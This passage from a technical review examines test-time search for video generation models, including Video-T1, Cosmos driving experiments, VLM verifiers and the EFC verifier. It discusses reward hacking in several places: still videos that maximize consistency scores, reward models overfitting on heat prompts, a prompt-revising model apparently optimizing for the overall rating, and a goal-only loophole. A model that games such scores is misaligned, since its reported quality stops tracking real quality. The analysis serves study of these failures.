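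A verifier that sees only a sample of frames can also miss brief glitches. Cheng and colleagues gave their VLM 24 of a clip's 89 frames, evenly spaced. A glitch lasting one frame has a 27% chance of appearing in that sample, while one lasting four frames is almost certain to appear. In their tests, halving the sample to 12 frames lowered the benchmark score only from 0.781 to 0.773, and doubling it to 48 raised the score to 0.782. But those tasks, such as moving a ball through a maze, unfold over many frames. Detecting brief flicker would probably depend more on how many frames are sampled.

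The most obvious way to exploit a consistency score is to generate a still video. These scores often measure how similar a video's frames are in the feature space of CLIP or DINO, so a video with identical frames gets the maximum similarity of 1. It also has no flicker, and its subject never changes shape. A search that used only such a score would favour still videos over moving ones.

### Thirty candidates and a tree of frames

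In *Video-T1*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran best-of-N, which they call random linear search, on six generators with up to 30 initial noises. They used VideoScore, VisionReward and a general VLM, VideoLLaMA3, as verifiers and scored the selected videos with VBench. With each verifier, the VBench total rose as the search grew and then levelled off. The size of the gain depended on the verifier, and averaging the verifiers' rankings raised the total further.

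Their other method, Tree-of-Frames, suits generators that build a clip in chronological order. A language model splits the prompt into an opening scene, an action and an ending. The search generates several opening frames and checks them against the opening scene. It then extends the surviving clips, sometimes in two versions each, and drops those that score below average for action and motion. Finally, it picks the clip with the best overall quality and prompt match. Tree-of-Frames reached similar VBench scores to linear search with about a third of the compute.

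The table shows results for three of the generators, using whichever of the two searches scored higher, so the gains are slightly flattering.

| Generator | VBench total | Quality | Semantic match | Multiple objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX-5B | 81.61 → 84.42 | 82.75 → 84.32 | 77.04 → 84.83 | 62.11 → 84.47 |
| Pyramid-Flow (FLUX) | 81.61 → 86.51 | 84.11 → 87.50 | 71.61 → 82.56 | 61.08 → 88.93 |
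| NOVA | 78.56 → 79.80 | 83.79 → 84.99 | 57.63 → 59.03 | 67.87 → 69.89 |

Judging from the figures, quality counts for four-fifths of the total score and semantic match for one-fifth, but semantic match accounts for more than half of CogVideoX-5B's gain. Search helped most with getting the right things into the clip, which a verifier can often check from a few frames.

Motion smoothness and temporal flickering improved much less. Liu and colleagues suggest that current generators can't control motion precisely and that flicker is hard to assess. There may also have been little room for improvement, since the driving clips in the next experiment scored 0.982 out of 1 for motion smoothness before any search. Some failures clearly came from the generator, which didn't produce believable hand movements for "A person is clapping" even with more candidates.

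These results show no sign of hacking with up to 30 candidates. VBench is a reasonable held-out evaluator here because its measures differ considerably from the verifiers, but it can't replace human judgements.

### Are rule-based rewards safer?

Cong, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Test-Time Scaling Improve World Foundation Model?*, searched with Cosmos, a generator that predicts how a scene will continue. They gave it nine frames of real driving footage and compared two kinds of verifier. One was VideoScore, restricted to visual quality and temporal consistency. The other, which they call rule-based rewards, measured the same two qualities with established metrics.

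The rule-based rewards gave better and more stable results, and Cong and colleagues found that these rewards agreed better with how the clips looked. They add that this matches the finding from the DeepSeek-R1 work that rule-based rewards are less prone to reward hacking. But DeepSeek-R1 is a language model whose rules could check, for example, whether a maths answer was correct, and no comparable rule can check whether a street scene is realistic.

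The label "rule-based" is also misleading. The visual-quality reward is the LAION aesthetic predictor, a network that was trained on people's ratings and has the biases described earlier. The consistency reward uses features from CLIP and DINO, which are also trained networks. The experiment therefore supports using these particular rewards for driving clips, but it did not measure hacking with either kind of verifier.

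Searching before a clip is finished is also difficult because Cosmos's full decoder takes about 137 seconds to turn its internal representation into sharp video. Cong and colleagues used a rough decoder that takes 0.015 seconds, and scores for its output followed the same trend as scores for the full decoder's output. At each stage, the search extended several partial clips and randomly chose which to keep, favoring those with better scores. This worked better than always keeping the top scorers, perhaps because early scores are unreliable, as they are in SMC.

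Twelve people also compared clips from the 4-billion-parameter Cosmos using search with clips from the 12-billion-parameter version without it, and they often preferred the smaller model's clips. Search evidently did not ruin those clips, but this comparison can't show whether a larger search produced better or worse clips than a smaller one.

### Do the selected clips move less?

The driving experiment is a good test for motion loss because its default rewards were temporal consistency and visual quality, and an attractive still image could score well on both. The table gives the best-of-N results for the smaller Cosmos model. FVD is a version of FID that compares whole clips instead of single frames, and lower is better for both. The last column is VideoScore's rating of how dynamic the clips are.

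| Candidates | FVD, nuScenes clips | FVD, Waymo clips | FID, Waymo clips | Dynamic rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 637.08 | 120.30 | 10.58 | 3.86 |
| 4 | 613.77 | 117.39 | 10.25 | 3.86 |
| 8 | 599.10 | 116.14 | 10.14 | 3.87 |
| 16 | 599.08 | 120.04 | 10.14 | 3.89 |

The dynamic rating rose by 0.03, but this is weak evidence that motion was preserved, because VideoScore's ratings hardly distinguish one aspect from another. When Cong and colleagues tried a greedy search with four candidates per stage, the ratings for visual quality, temporal consistency, dynamics and factual consistency all fell by 0.18 to 0.20. Ratings that move together like this probably reflect a general impression of the video.

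The Waymo figures are more suspicious. FVD improved up to 8 candidates and then lost nearly all the gain at 16, while FID held steady. Less motion, or less varied motion, would produce this pattern because FID doesn't depend on the order of frames. FVD also got worse between 4 and 16 candidates in both stage-by-stage searches, from 116.51 to 121.07 in one and from 114.27 to 120.48 in the other. Cong and colleagues don't discuss the reversal. It could be chance, since the results have no error bars and best-of-N showed no reversal on the nuScenes clips. Plotting the amount of movement in the selected clips against the number of candidates would help to show whether it is.

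Song and colleagues provide another ambiguous result. They animated a reference image with CogVideoX-5B and picked the best of five clips. With Gemini-3-Pro as the verifier, subject consistency rose from 94.34 to 95.68 and background consistency from 96.42 to 97.37. Either better clips or clips with less motion would raise these scores. The benchmark can measure the amount of motion, but the five dimensions they report don't include it.

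Their text-to-video results give some indirect evidence that search did not strongly favour still clips, which should have lowered motion scores. On T2V-CompBench, which scores motion as a separate category, best-of-5 with four different verifiers gave CogVideoX-5B motion scores between 26.2 and 28.6, compared with 26.6 without search. With Veo 3.1, a much stronger generator, three verifiers all raised the motion score, from 51.2 to between 52.0 and 55.6.

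CogVideoX-5B's score for attributes that stay the same during the clip rose from 62 to about 80 out of 100, but its score for attributes that change stayed at about 2. The generator almost never makes such changes, so the search has few to select.

The clearest reported fall is in the correctness of motion, not the amount. In *Rethinking Prompt Design for Inference-time Scaling in Text-to-Visual Generation*, Kim, Xu and colleagues (2025) searched with VideoAlign, a learned reward model, and scored the selected videos on VBench 2.0, a newer benchmark that includes tests of commonsense and physics. With the smaller Wan2.1 generator, best-of-20 lowered the camera-motion score from 41.38 to 37.93 and motion rationality from 38.10 to 35.71. These percentages would correspond to a drop from 12 to 11 successes out of 29 for camera motion and from 16 to 15 out of 42 for motion rationality, so each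 fall may amount to a single clip. With the larger Wan2.1, best-of-10 raised both scores.

Less motion isn't always a fault, either. Jiang, Lu and Gao (2026), in *Sampling headroom is not selection gain*, built a selector that penalizes excess motion on one physics benchmark and rewards adequate motion on a robotics benchmark. Ma and colleagues had concluded from work on images that each task needs its own search set-up, and how a selector should treat motion also seems to depend on the task.

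### Higher totals, worse physics

Song and colleagues' results on VBench 2.0 look more like a trade-off between scores. They again chose the best of five CogVideoX-5B clips. VideoScore2, a successor to VideoScore, reasons about a clip before scoring it. The three general VLMs rated how well each clip matched the prompt on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Verifier | Total | Controllability | Human fidelity | Physics |
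|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.98 | 23.81 | 80.13 | 38.57 |
| VQAScore | 46.95 | 30.96 | 79.85 | 42.49 |
| GPT-4o | 46.15 | 28.25 | 80.05 | 41.03 |
| GPT-5.1 | 45.28 | 29.81 | 78.83 | 33.88 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 44.76 | 28.79 | 79.69 | 31.05 |
| VideoScore2 | 43.97 | 26.92 | 78.09 | 35.46 |

All five verifiers raised the total score, but three lowered the physics score by 3 to 8 points. Human fidelity, which covers things like plausible anatomy, also fell slightly in every row. Search could therefore make a clip of a falling glass less realistic even as the total score improved.

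Rating prompt match instead of physics doesn't seem to explain the VLMs' results. GPT-4o also rated prompt match, and the physics score rose when it was the verifier. VQAScore, which measures prompt match too, did best. The differences between verifiers could partly be chance, since there was only one small budget and no confidence intervals.

### Can verifiers find the good clips?

Kim, Xu and colleagues also built a benchmark to test verifiers on best-of-N selection. It has 410 prompts, each with several clips that match it fully and several that match it only in part. The clips come from various generators, and human annotators decided by majority vote which clips matched. A verifier is correct if it gives its highest score to a fully matching clip.

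| Verifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| UnifiedReward | 0.498 |
| VisionReward | 0.571 |
| VideoAlign | 0.693 |
| A VLM answering yes/no questions about each part of the prompt | 0.700 |
| Element-level Factual Correction (EFC) | 0.763 |

EFC is the researchers' own verifier. It splits the prompt into elements, has a VLM describe the clip, and checks each element against the description. If the description is inconclusive, EFC asks an open question, such as "What colour is the car?", instead of "Is the car red?" The open question is meant to counter VLMs' tendency to answer "yes", and it might also have helped with the clock that had "4:45" written on its face.

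Even EFC chose a flawed clip nearly a quarter of the time, and VisionReward, one of the verifiers in *Video-T1*, did so 43% of the time. With 410 prompts, the gap between VideoAlign and the yes/no questions could easily be due to chance. The test may be easier than a real search, because its clips come from different generators and could differ more than candidates from a single generator. It measures how well clips match their prompts, so it doesn't show which verifiers favour motionless or physically impossible clips.

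A wider search may not help when the verifier is poor. Jiang and colleagues tested this on Physics-IQ, which compares a generator's continuation of a filmed scene with what really happened. Across 192 scenes, increasing the number of candidates from 4 to 16 raised the score of the best available clip by 9.23 points (95% confidence interval 7.44 to 11.14), but the verifiers they tested could not reliably find those better clips.

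| How the clip was chosen, from 4 candidates | Wan2.2-5B | ABot-14B | Cosmos3-Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| First clip, no selection | 25.07 | 40.52 | 27.72 |
| VideoReward, a general preference model | 25.76 | 39.62 | 29.89 |
| Flow residual | 25.30 | 41.07 | 31.31 |
| Jiang and colleagues' selector | 30.81 | 44.01 | 34.98 |
| Selection using the real outcome | 32.19 | 45.67 | 36.83 |

The flow residual measures how much the generator's predictions change when a little noise is added to the finished clip, and it favours clips whose predictions change least. A generator can be consistently wrong about physics, so stable predictions don't guarantee a correct clip. Jiang and colleagues' selector did much better by combining its motion penalty with information from earlier scenes. But they chose this version after seeing the results, so it still needs a fresh test.

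They explain the shortfall with the normal model from earlier sections, in which the gain is proportional to the verifier's correlation with true quality. In their data, differences in this correlation explained about 63% of the variation in how much of the gain a search recovered. A verifier with a correlation near 0 wastes compute but leaves quality roughly unchanged, so it doesn't cause a downturn. The drop in VideoReward's score on ABot-14B is small enough to fit this case.

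### When VLM feedback changes the prompt or the model

Some recent methods use a verifier's criticisms to change what the generator makes. Kim, Xu and colleagues use half their budget to generate ordinary candidates, then use EFC to find parts of the prompt that most of the best clips get wrong. A language model rewrites the prompt to stress those parts, and the generator makes new clips from the most successful noises. With the smaller Wan2.1, this raised the average score for controllability and creativity to 65.45, compared with 57.73 for best-of-20 and 51.57 without search.

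The most direct report of verifier hacking in video comes from the same runs. On prompts about heat and temperature, the score fell from 86.25 without search to 81.48 with best-of-20 and 70.37 with prompt revision. Kim, Xu and colleagues attribute the fall to the reward model overfitting to exact numbers instead of scoring broader physical plausibility. This explanation is believable, but they don't test it, and the last two scores match 22 and 19 successes out of 27, which suggests a small sample.

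Too much feedback can also do harm. Rewriting the prompt to fix each clip's individual faults lowered the video score from 0.711 to 0.619, while fixing only shared faults raised it to 0.754. In *VQQA*, Song and colleagues describe a system that asks questions about each clip and revises the prompt to fix the faults it finds. They found that repeated revisions could drift away from the original request. The system picks the clip that best matches the original prompt, and using the last clip instead lowered the average benchmark score by about 1 point.

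Song and colleagues also showed the overall rating to the model that revises the prompt. The average score fell from 53.77 to 53.11, and they suggest that the model began optimizing for the rating instead of fixing specific faults. That would be a form of hacking, but the score fell with only one of the two VLMs they tried and rose slightly with the other.

For each prompt, Cheng and colleagues adjust a small set of weights added to the generator, so their method is closer to single-prompt fine-tuning than to noise search. A VLM writes one question about the goal and usually one to three about how the clip should reach it. The method then uses gradients to update the added weights so that the generator produces clips for which the VLM answers "yes".

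The questions about the process closed at least one loophole. In a task about moving a snail to a damp area, optimizing only for the goal produced a clip in which a hand brought in a second snail, which the VLM's goal question could not rule out.

On a benchmark that scores clips with task-specific detectors, the method raised the average from 0.666 to 0.781. Picking the best of five clips by the benchmark's own score reached only 0.683. With a fixed number of optimization steps, the score peaked at 0.783 after 20 steps and fell to 0.778 after 40, which Cheng and colleagues see as possible over-optimization. The drop is tiny, but this is one of the few video results that show how a held-out score changes as optimization continues. FVD also worsened, from 21.90 to 23.37, consistent with the slight visual artefacts they noticed.

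They also had people check whether 200 clips completed the task. Optimization reduced failures from 39% to 18% on one benchmark and from 67% to 29% on another, so most of the improvement was real. Of the 47 failures that remained, 38 occurred because the VLM generated the right questions but failed to detect a visible fault, such as a small unchanged part of a pencil that was supposed to turn red.
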